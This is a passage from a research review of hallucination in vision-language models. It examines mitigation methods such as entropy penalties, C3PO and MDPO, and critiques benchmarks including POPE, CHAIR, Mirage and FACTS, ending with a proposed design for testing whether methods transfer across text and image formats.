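Ma and colleagues detect these steps with a measure called visual entropy. For each image token, they calculate how strongly it suggests the next word. The entropy is meant to be low when a few parts of the image suggest the word and high when the support is spread evenly. If it exceeds 0.5, they multiply the word's probability by

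e^(−αE),

where E is the entropy and α is 0.75. A word with E = 1 keeps 47% of its original probability before rescaling, and a word with E = 0.1 keeps 93%.

The published formula behaves as described only if the values for all the image tokens add up to 1, but the definition doesn't include a step to ensure this. Without that step, a word that no part of the image suggests would have an entropy near 0 and avoid the penalty.

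In their key experiment, they applied the penalty to different parts of PixelReasoner-7B's reasoning. CHAIR-s is the share of descriptions that mention an object that isn't in the image, and MathVista contains math problems with images.

| Steps adjusted | CHAIR-s | MathVista accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.0% | 62.6% |
| Normal steps only | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| All steps | 16.1% | 61.4% |
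| Divergent steps only | 15.4% | 64.0% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the divergent steps. But the program identifies those steps by their high visual entropy, which is also what the penalty acts on. The penalty therefore has little to change in normal steps, so its effect there would be small even if many errors began in them.

In a second comparison, which avoids this problem, Ma and colleagues replaced their penalty at the same divergent steps with PAI, an existing method that boosts attention to the image. CHAIR-s fell only to 19.6%. Fading attention may explain some of the errors at these steps, though a stronger boost might have lowered CHAIR-s further.

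The penalty also helped on yes-or-no questions. Judging from the published scores on the hardest part of POPE, false "yes" answers fell from 12% to 4% for R1-Onevision-7B and from roughly 15% to 9% for PixelReasoner-7B. The tables don't include the length or coverage of descriptions, so CHAIR-s could have fallen partly because the models mentioned fewer objects.

Qian and colleagues locate the errors at transition words such as "however", where the model's predictions of the next word are often uncertain. They report that more than 70% of errors came right after such points and that attention to the image was low there. When the model itself wrote "Let me check", its attention did not return to the image, unlike with the inserted sentences in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*. Even when the researchers prompted the model to reflect, it corrected itself in only 8 of 72 cases.

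Their remedy uses reinforcement learning to reward attention to the image at uncertain points, along with a procedure that teaches the model to pause and check. On MMHal-Bench, the base model scored 3.50 out of 6. Rewarding correct answers alone raised this to 3.81, adding the attention reward raised it to 3.92, and the full method reached 4.12. Half the total gain therefore came from rewarding correct answers. *Remember-R1* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to counter visual forgetting, but acts on the reasoning itself instead of showing the image again.

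### Length or context in long descriptions

Models also invent objects more often towards the end of ordinary image descriptions, which involve no written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues (ICCV 2025) asked whether length itself is responsible. They had three models describe 500 COCO photographs and recorded where in each description the invented objects appeared.

They then changed the context in two ways. In one test they cropped each image to the central third of its area, and in the other they put two sentences about the image into the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier, and adding more sentences to the prompt made them appear earlier still.

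Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model starts to invent details when it runs out of things it can recognise but still has to produce a complete, coherent description. Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation for GPT-4o's longer biographies, which used the most reliable facts first.

The cropping test is the stronger of the two because it adds no text. Extra sentences in the prompt also dilute attention to the image, so the fading account predicts earlier errors in that test too. But cropping cuts some objects in half, which could make them harder to recognise from the start.

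The same hallucinated objects also often recurred across answers. When the researchers used five different prompts for each image, about 30% of the hallucinations were objects that appeared in only one of the five answers. A detector that looks for disagreement between answers would miss many of the rest.

Zheng and colleagues use this regularity in a method called HalTrapper. It adds "There is also" to a finished description to prompt the model to invent an object, and separately asks the model to describe what might lie outside the frame. It then flags objects in the original description as possible hallucinations if they match the out-of-frame descriptions or if their attention patterns resemble those of the invented object. Contrastive decoding, with the list of flagged objects added to the second pass, makes those objects less likely to appear.

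With LLaVA-1.5 and greedy decoding, CHAIR-s fell from 52.2% to 41.6%. The descriptions stayed about 100 tokens long and mentioned 80.1% of the real objects, compared with 80.3% before. This is good evidence that a model can write long descriptions with fewer invented objects and little loss of content. The gain was smaller with the newer Qwen2-VL on AMBER, where the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 50.3% to 46.1% and coverage fell from 71.8% to 70.9%.

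### Compressing and correcting the reasoning

If long reasoning distracts a model from the image, shortening the reasoning should help. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, tested this with a two-stage method called C3PO. First, a program deletes the 10% of reasoning tokens it rates least important, and the model trains on the shortened text. The second stage is a form of DPO in which the preferred examples contain reasoning that a stronger model has corrected. The rejected examples include the model's own reasoning and answers it gave when the researchers masked part of the image or told it to make things up.

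The first table shows CHAIR-s for free descriptions of 300 COCO images.

| Model | Original | Compression only | Full C3PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7% | 39.7% | 35.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0% | 40.7% | 40.0% |
| MM-R1 | 37.0% | 35.3% | 35.0% |
| ThinkLite | 41.7% | 41.3% | 38.0% |

On average, the full method lowered CHAIR-s by 3.4 points, and compression alone accounts for only 0.6 of them. Compression made R1-Onevision worse. With 300 images, a change of two points is six descriptions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Deleting 10% of the tokens is a weak test of whether length causes hallucination.

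The second table covers yes-or-no questions, using the hardest part of POPE. The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Present objects recognised | False "yes" answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Onevision | 81.9% → 82.4% | 71.4% → 74.5% | 7.5% → 9.8% |
| Orsta-R1 | 84.1% → 85.0% | 71.8% → 75.5% | 3.5% → 5.4% |
| MM-Eureka | 83.5% → 85.2% | 69.8% → 73.9% | 2.9% → 3.4% |
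| MM-R1 | 84.0% → 85.6% | 70.9% → 75.3% | 3.0% → 4.1% |
| ThinkLite | 82.8% → 85.0% | 67.7% → 73.4% | 2.2% → 3.5% |

On POPE, C3PO raised accuracy for all five models, but the models also claimed to see absent objects slightly more often. They had been answering "no" too often, and C3PO helped them recognise more of the objects that were there. The evidence that C3PO reduces hallucination therefore comes from the descriptions, although Fang and colleagues also call the POPE results a substantial reduction in hallucination.

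Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, argue that ordinary DPO hardly trains the reasoning at all. When they made the reasoning identical in both members of each pair, so that only the answers differed, the trained model hallucinated about as often as with ordinary DPO. They therefore add a loss that keeps the answer the same and changes the reasoning before it:

loss = −log σ(β × [r(answer, sound reasoning) − r(answer, damaged reasoning)]).

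MDPO made the same kind of comparison with two images. Here, the damaged version of the reasoning lacks the 20% of tokens with the highest attention to the image.

Descriptions improved much more than with C3PO. CHAIR-s fell from 36.7% to 21.7% for R1-Onevision and from 34.0% to 21.3% for MM-Eureka. On the hardest part of POPE, false "yes" answers fell from 22.3% to 5.9% for R1-Onevision but rose from 4.2% to 6.9% for MM-Eureka.

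This training could also succeed without the model using the image, because reasoning with a fifth of its words missing looks damaged even to a reader who can't see the picture. Kong and colleagues removed several components of their method one at a time, but they don't report a control without the image.

Differences between papers make all these gains harder to judge. R1-Onevision's baseline accuracy on the hardest part of POPE is 76.5% in Kong and colleagues' paper, 78.5% in Ma and colleagues', 81.9% in Fang and colleagues' and 82.5% in Qian and colleagues'. This six-point range is larger than most of the improvements. One possible cause is how software extracts the model's answers. Fang and colleagues mention that on AMBER the model doesn't always begin with "yes" or "no" as instructed, so they used another model to extract its answer.

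### The same problem as text and as an image

Several studies from 2026 directly test whether reasoning transfers by giving one model the same problem as text and as an image. The image is usually a picture of the written problem.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models did worse and wrote shorter reasoning when a problem was given as a picture instead of text. Training them to write long reasoning for pictures, using their own reasoning as examples, recovered the lost performance. These models reasoned too little, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found on perception tests. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Once a model has read a mathematics problem correctly, the remaining work is the same as in text, but it can't determine whether a photograph contains a fork by reasoning longer.

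*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) adds a third condition, in which the model works from text extracted from the picture. If a model solved 90% of problems as text, 88% from the extracted text and 75% directly from the picture, misreading would explain only two points of the 15-point gap. Every model in the study did worse on pictures, even though text extraction could recover the problems' content from them.

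Step-by-step prompting doesn't reliably close the gap. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) tested it on cases where the supplied information conflicts with what a model remembers, and found that its effect varied between models. Gemma's gap narrowed slightly, but partly because the model relied more on its memory when the input was text.

These comparisons measure correct answers, not invented details. They also use pictures of written problems, which, unlike photographs, have an exact equivalent in words. To run the same test on free descriptions of photographs, researchers would first have to decide what the text version should include.

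Most of the evidence on attention and hallucination comes from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, partly because researchers need access to a model's internals to measure or change its attention. Larger models may do better. Liu and colleagues found that 7B models were steadier than 3B models as reasoning grew longer. *TokenSwap* (2026), which compares text questions with versions that include images, found that more training compute only slightly narrowed the performance gap between the two. Reasoning models had a smaller gap than other models, averaging 10.1%, so training a model to reason may help it use images on some tasks even if it increases hallucination on others.

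## How accurate the existing tests are

Designers of image benchmarks usually assume that a model needs the image to answer correctly. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by removing the images.

### High scores without the image

One test used 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent each one without a picture. Models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 families confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt included extra instructions of the kind evaluators often add.

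The researchers then ran four frontier models on six established benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

The models averaged 70% to 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

Some of this is due to lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues used only the yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, so random guessing would score 50%. A model that scores 80% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have a mirage score of 63% (50/80), even if it learned nothing from the wording of the questions.

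The counts that Asadi and colleagues publish for three models on three of the benchmarks also imply lower mirage scores, from 47% to 75%. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them. The gain from images was therefore larger than the score without them, which Asadi and colleagues say never happened. The counts may come from separate runs, but the headline range probably understates how much this model used the images.

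In another experiment, the researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, after removing every image. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The comparison favours the small model because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions written in the same way. The result is good evidence that many answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions, but not that the frontier models got their scores by doing so.

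Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method undercounts them. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when told to guess than when sent the question as if the image were there. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, guessing did worse in 23 subjects and better in five. MMMU-Pro's designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered 48% correctly without images, compared with 25% for random choice among four options.

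Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question alone when it is told to guess, but also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if it had an image. They found that naming the dataset in the prompt raised accuracy, which fits this account. They did not test the mechanism directly, and the instruction to guess may just shorten the model's reasoning.

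### What B-Clean removes

The proposed remedy is a filter called B-Clean. It gives every model being compared the questions without their images and doesn't mention that the images are missing. It then deletes each question that at least one model answered correctly and compares the models on the rest.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
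| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions, but many of them may have been sound. If three models choose at random among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so B-Clean would delete about half of a benchmark with no flawed questions. With ten models, it would delete 89%. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing cleaned scores with those of models that were not part of the filtering.

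All three models got the surviving questions wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random choice, so it may often have kept an answer suggested by the text even when it had the images. Questions with a wrong gold answer also tend to survive, since models seldom match it, and they lower the score of a model that reads the images well.

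The order of the models changed on two benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. They now differ by about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, argue that cleaning the questions can fix mirages in which a model answers from the wording, but not those in which it builds an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They trained probes on the hidden states of two open models, and the probes detected mirage-like answers best on VQA-RAD, where short questions give few clues. They present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis and have not tested what causes the answers. Their labels are also indirect. An answer given with the image counts as mirage-like if it closely matches the one given without it, but the two could also match because the image confirms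 a good guess.

### Wrong labels in POPE

Tests designed for hallucination have other weaknesses. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that no single measure of faithfulness to images has become standard, and that researchers usually report POPE and CHAIR. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) still relies on both to evaluate its new mitigation method, using LLaVA-1.5 and two other early models.

POPE's most common version takes its answers from COCO's object labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. COCO's annotators had labelled parsley on a plate as broccoli and a scooter as a motorcycle, and had missed people in the background. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separately reviewed a sample of POPE and judged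 84% of it valid, close to the 85% that *RePOPE*'s figures imply.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and re-ranked 17 models. The table shows five of these models, with scores averaged over the three kinds of absent object.

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 and rank, original labels | F1 and rank, corrected labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1%, 1st | 91.3%, 10th |
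| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9%, 3rd | 94.2%, 1st |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 58.3% | 88.8%, 11th | 88.2%, 17th |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7%, 12th | 94.1%, 2nd |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4%, 14th | 92.9%, 4th |

Only 1.4 points separated first place from twelfth under the original labels, so label errors could easily reorder the models. Most of the wrong labels were "yes" where the correct answer was "no", so the original test favoured models that answer "yes" readily. On the questions about random objects, correcting the labels nearly doubled the number of hallucinations (false "yes" answers) counted for most models.

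This also affects the evidence on visual contrastive decoding, which made LLaVA answer "yes" more often on the random COCO questions. That looked like an improvement because half of the original labels were "yes". Only 42% are "yes" in the corrected set, so some of the method's 1.5-point gain over greedy decoding may have come from matching wrong labels.

As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that can answer after a single view of the image. POPE's original labels marked 234 of these answers wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. The corrections also raised the AUC of the system's reliability score from about 0.80 to 0.89, so wrong labels can make a good score look worse than it is.

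### Whether yes-or-no scores predict errors in descriptions

Even with perfect labels, POPE would measure only answers to direct questions. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) had 11 vision-language models describe 5,000 COCO images in detail. For each of COCO's 80 kinds of object, three text models then judged whether the description implied that the object was present. Each text model answered three versions of the question, and a verdict counted only if all nine answers agreed.

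The models' ranking on these descriptions correlated at just 0.2 with their ranking on POPE. With 11 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. This is a reason not to use POPE as a substitute for testing descriptions, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The models also had only about 7 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for larger or newer ones.

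A model can hallucinate an object when asked about it directly, even if it left that object out of its description of the picture. In one example, LLaVA-v1.5 described a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a moving car and didn't mention a traffic light. When asked whether the picture contained one, it incorrectly said yes.

Kaul and colleagues also extended POPE by asking about all 80 kinds of object for every image. The correlation with descriptions rose to 0.4, and precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7% for LLaVA-v1.5. They conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. But much of a fall like this comes simply from asking about more absent objects. Suppose a model recognises 90% of present objects and gives false "yes" answers on 5% of absent ones. With three present and three absent objects per image, its precision is 95%. With three present and 77 absent, the same rates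 give a precision of 41%.

CHAIR measures hallucination in descriptions, but it finds objects by matching words. It can count a "toilet seat" as a chair, and when a description says that a fruit display would be inviting to shoppers, it counts "shoppers" as a hallucinated person. Kaul and colleagues checked a sample of its results against human judgement and estimated that 9% of the hallucinations it reported were false alarms, compared with 4% for their own method.

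### Small changes to the prompt

Yan and colleagues ran several benchmarks twice on 20 versions of nine older vision-language models, then again with reworded prompts. They also had people check a sample of the answers for hallucinations. Each figure in the table is a correlation between two sets of model scores.

| Test | Format | Same prompts, second run | Reworded prompts | Human evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
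| POPE | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER questions | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER descriptions | Description, scored with CHAIR | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Description, wider range of objects | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | Open questions, graded by GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| HQH | Open questions, checked by GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The rewording was more drastic for the yes-or-no tests, where it turned each question into a negative one with the opposite answer. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and the model answered "yes" only 2.1% of the time. Trouble with negation could explain much of this.

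Just replacing the prompt "Describe the image" with "Provide a description of the image" shortened one InstructBLIP model's answers from 81 words to 11 and lowered its CHAIR score on AMBER from 8.5% to 3.1%.

The figure for MMHal-Bench bears on several earlier results, including those for MDPO and SAFE. Yan and colleagues think language models are poor at giving an answer an overall grade for hallucination. Their benchmark, HQH, instead has GPT-4o decide whether the main answer matches a reference and count any further statements that contradict the image. This method agreed much better with human judgments, but others need to repeat the evaluation because the benchmark's designers ran it themselves.

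### Finding the errors in long descriptions

A model that judges long descriptions has to notice individual mistakes. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 image descriptions written by Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged over 200 words. Human annotators corrected the factual errors, and their changes marked which words were hallucinated. About 63% of the descriptions contained an error, ranging from 26% for nature photographs to 90% for film posters.

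The models had to copy each description and tag the hallucinated words. In a second test, the researchers planted errors in the corrected descriptions. They used another model to screen out errors it could spot from the text alone, so that finding the rest would require looking at the image. The table gives token-level F1 scores.

| Model | Real errors | Planted errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
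| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

On real errors, the best model found 16% of the hallucinated words, and 15% of the words it tagged were hallucinated. Errors about text within images were the easiest to find, and errors about spatial relations were among the hardest. Models also tended to miss errors that fit a familiar setting, such as a mention of a Safari icon that wasn't in the dock of a Mac screen.

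The size of the gap between natural and planted errors is uncertain. More than a third of the original descriptions contained no errors, so recall is undefined for them and the average depends on how those descriptions are scored. Exact tagging is also harder than judging whether a sentence is wrong. Still, planted errors seem to be much easier to find, so tests that rely on them, like Obeso and colleagues' test of their labelling model, may overstate how well a checker finds natural ones. The models ranked similarly on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.86, so planted errors may still be useful for comparing models.

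### How checking errors distort scores for long text

Programs that check long text claim by claim avoid the problem of reading an image, but they also make mistakes. If a share p of the claims is true, and the checker accepts true claims with probability a and false ones with probability b, then

measured precision = a × p + b × (1 − p).

The error rates that Obeso and colleagues found for their labelling model mean that it labels 84.2% of true claims as true (a = 0.842), along with 19.4% of false ones (b = 0.194). A text with 90% true claims would then score 77.7%, and one with 95% would score 81.0%, so a real gain of five points would be measured as about three.

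If a and b stay the same, the more accurate text still scores higher. But a mitigation method can change them, because a checker that relies on search results finds support more easily for well-documented facts. Suppose a method leads the model to write about better-documented facts, and a rises to 0.90. Measured precision at p = 90% would rise from 77.7% to 82.9%, although the text is no more accurate. To rule this out, researchers would need to have people check samples of the model's text from before and after the method is applied.

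Human checking is slow and fairly expensive. Wang and colleagues paid annotators 17 yuan (a little over $2) for each image description with an error and 12 yuan for each one without. At those prices, the whole set would cost about 15,000 yuan, which is reasonable for a test but not for training that needs new checks at every step.

Results also depend on the choice of text benchmark. *CrossCheckGPT* (2024) compared how nine hallucination benchmarks scored the same systems. Scores on TriviaQA's short questions correlated at 0.15 with scores on one set of news summaries and at −0.72 with scores on another. Scores on the two sets of summaries correlated at −0.03 with each other. A method tested on only one kind of long text could therefore perform quite differently on another.

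### Suites that cover text and images

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite from Google that gives the same models four tests and averages the scores. Two tests use short questions, which models answer from memory in one and with web search in the other. The third requires long answers based on a supplied document, and the fourth uses questions about images. The table shows six of the 15 models.

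| Model | From memory | With search | Long answers from a document | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 54.7% | 25.7% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both sets of short questions, but about five points lower on long answers and level with it on images, so its higher average came entirely from the short questions. Across all 15 models, the ranking on questions from memory correlates at 0.28 with the ranking on long answers and at 0.54 with the ranking on images. Short-answer scores are therefore a weak guide to the other tasks. Because these comparisons are between whole models, we can't tell from them whether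 a particular mitigation method carries over.

The main score also gives no credit for declining to answer. On the questions to be answered from memory, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast both got about 16% right. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and got about 16% wrong, while Grok 4 Fast got about 70% wrong. Cheng and colleagues publish the rates of declining separately, but the overall ranking treats these two results as equal.

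The test with long answers guards against evasion. In the first version, which Google DeepMind (2024) describes, language models disqualified any response that failed to address the request, then judged whether the document supported the remaining responses. The first check would catch a reply like the one about garden designers in general, but neither check measures how much of the relevant content an acceptable answer includes.

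The image test measures coverage more directly. For each of about 1,500 questions, people listed the essential facts and other relevant ones. An answer counts as accurate only if a language model finds that it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. One description of a mural covered all four essential facts but gave the wrong colour and position for the artist's signature, so it failed. As when a biography is marked as a whole, longer answers have more chances to fail. Because one error can fail a whole answer, a score of 46% doesn't mean that over half of the statements are false.

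The judge is also unreliable on individual answers. When Cheng and colleagues compared it with people, 63.4% of the contradictions it flagged were real, and it found 78.3% of those that people had marked. It accepted only 64.2% of the answers that people considered complete enough, even though answers needed only about half of the essential facts to qualify. Separate scores for coverage and contradictions are still useful because they show differences that a single accuracy figure would hide. GPT-5's answers avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's (64.7% against 58.8%) but covered the essential facts less often (59.9% against 67.7%).

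Scores on the image test changed little over the following months. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI leaderboards, reported in March 2026 that Gemini 2.5 Pro still led the image test with 46.9%, while GPT-5.2 led the test of long answers with 76.2%.

Surge AI, a data company, publishes scores for more recent models on Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts. Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 46.2%. A low score could come from invented readings, refusals to answer or mistakes in later calculations.

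## An evaluation that would show whether a method carries over

The FACTS suite compares whole models, and each of its tests uses different questions. To find out whether a mitigation method carries over, researchers would need to test one model on the same facts in every format, with and without the method.

### The same facts in four conditions

Suppose researchers choose ten facts about each of several hundred subjects. Each fact then appears in four kinds of request:

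| | Text input | Image input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short answer | "In which city was Albert Einstein born?" | A photograph, with "In which city was this man born?" |
| Long answer | "Write an account of Albert Einstein's life", followed by the ten facts to include | The photograph, with "Write an account of this man's life" and the same list |

The same vision-language model has to answer all four. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) even kept the format constant by attaching an uninformative image, such as random pixels, to its text questions.

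Because the long requests list the ten facts, researchers can compare the same facts in all four conditions. They would also check every other claim in the long answers, since the requests constrain those claims least.

The gain is the fall in the error rate, which is the share of the model's claims that are false. Then

transfer = gain in the new condition ÷ gain for short answers to text questions.

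This table uses invented numbers:

| Condition (invented data) | Errors without the method | Errors with it | Gain | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answer, text | 20% | 10% | 10 points | – |
| Long answer, text | 25% | 17% | 8 points | 80% |
| Short answer, image | 30% | 23% | 7 points | 70% |
| Long answer, image | 40% | 39% | 1 point | 10% |

The method keeps most of its gain when either longer answers or images are introduced alone. Longer answers reduce the gain by 2 points and images reduce it by 3. If these losses added up, the gain for long answers about images would be 5 points, but it is only 1. Tests on biographies and on short questions about images would both have made the method look reliable.

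Researchers should choose the scale in advance, because it affects the result. The method removes half of the errors in short text answers and about a third of those in long ones. Transfer to long text is 64% instead of 80% when measured as the share of errors removed.

### What paired studies have found

Existing studies cover parts of this design. ul Islam and colleagues compared short and long answers to text requests. Several other studies compared text with images, using short answers.

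Ashok and colleagues tested seven vision-language models on questions about everyday objects, dishes and landmarks, and on sums that included a handwritten digit. The models answered correctly 84.7% of the time when the question named the subject and 42.1% of the time when only the picture identified it. To separate recognition errors from gaps in knowledge, the researchers kept a question only if the model recognised the subject and answered correctly when given both the picture and the name.

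This filter also inflates the gap. The model had already answered every remaining question correctly when given the name, so its text score was bound to be high. The researchers also removed questions that the model could answer with an uninformative image, which takes easy points mainly from the image condition.

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* reports smaller drops in accuracy on a test that filtered only for recognition, at 4.3 points for Qwen2-VL and 17.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. When asked to name a person's spouse or parent, the models often named the person in the picture instead.

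*VisualSimpleQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has 500 questions, each written in a text form and an image form. It did not filter for recognition, so the accuracy gap between the two forms includes questions where the model failed to identify the subject of the image. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 77.6% with text to 67.6% with images. The results for QVQ-72B show why a test should count refusals separately. It was slightly more accurate with images (46.2% against 42.2%), but its share of wrong answers rose from 13.0% to 53.6%, because it declined to answer 44.8% of the text questions and almost none of the image questions.

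Vo and colleagues measured how often each kind of failure occurred in four models. On questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the models failed to recognise the subject in 9% to 23% of cases. In another 14% to 21%, they recognised it but gave the right answer only when the question included the name. In about 37%, they recognised it but still answered wrongly when the question included the name, so they probably lacked the fact. For plants and animals, this last failure occurred in 51% to 64% of cases.

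Min, Kim and colleagues had instead traced most errors to recognition. The difference may be partly due to how Vo and colleagues tested recognition. They gave the model names to accept or reject, which is easier than naming the subject unprompted.

*Too Late to Recall* also tests a method, so its results can be used to calculate transfer. The researchers asked short factual questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step. For nine of the 14 models, the text results came from the text-only model inside the vision-language model, so the two sets of results differ in training as well as input. The other five models were trained on images and text together from the start, and each produced both sets of its own results.

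| Model | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with images | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% → 79% | 71% → 77% | 150% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% → 70% | 63% → 70% | 175% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 53% | 46% → 57% | 157% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% → 41% | 40% → 46% | 600% |
| GPT-4o | 77% → 79% | 73% → 79% | 300% |

Step-by-step prompting raised scores by an average of 3.6 points with text and 7.2 with images, so its benefit carried over in full. It may help more with images because the model can write down the subject's name before recalling the fact. The test excluded subjects that the models did not recognise, so the result doesn't apply to recognition errors.

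The 600% for Gemma 3 12B comes from dividing by a gain of one point, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions. Researchers should therefore report both gains beside the ratio, and leave the ratio out when the gain on short text is close to zero.

### Controls

The studies of contrastive decoding and of training without images found gains that owed little to the intended mechanism. A transfer test needs to control for other causes of such gains in every condition where they could apply.

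| Control | Explanation it rules out |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding without the method | The method only makes the model pick more probable tokens |
| A constant or random change of the same average size | Any push on the model's scores would do as well, such as a general push towards "yes" |
| No image, both in training and in testing | The model gets the gain from the wording |
| A wrong image of the same kind | The model responds to the type of picture and ignores what it shows |
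| Answers of matched length | The method only makes answers shorter |
| The unmodified model tested twice | The test finds gains where none exist |

The main comparison should sample several answers per question at the model's normal temperature, with greedy decoding as a separate baseline. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study.

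For decoding methods, researchers could reuse Bendre and colleagues' controls, which are a constant for yes-or-no questions and random numbers for long answers. For preference training, they could train a second copy of the model on the same pairs after shuffling which answer is marked as preferred.

For the wrong image, evaluators could replace Einstein's photograph with one of Niels Bohr. A model that uses the picture should then give Bohr's birthplace. If a model still answers "Ulm", it is probably relying on the wording of the request.

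Researchers could match length by scoring only the first 20 claims of each answer, but Zhao and colleagues found that models tend to state their most reliable facts first. Cutting a long answer to 20 claims would therefore keep its most reliable part. Asking for the same number of words with and without the method is fairer, provided that the answers come out about equally long.

Testing the unmodified model twice checks the whole procedure, including the checker and the statistics, because any difference between the two runs beyond the expected noise must come from a fault in the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples from one model.

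### What to measure

For short answers, the test should count how many are correct, wrong and declined. For long answers, it should score factual precision, coverage of the listed facts, and relevance, meaning the share of claims that help answer the request.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) describes how to build the list of facts from retrieved documents and weight each fact by importance. Leaving relativity out of an account of Einstein's life would then lower the score more than leaving out the violin.

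Methods that make a model decline more often also need to be compared on both error rate and the share of questions answered. Ashok and colleagues used two detectors to decide which questions about food photographs a model should answer. With one, the model answered 56.8% and got 15.9% of those wrong. With the other, it answered 59.2% and got 16.8% wrong. Neither detector is clearly better, because the model answered more questions with the second but got a larger share of them wrong. Adjusting the thresholds until the model answers the same share of questions with each detector would show which is better.

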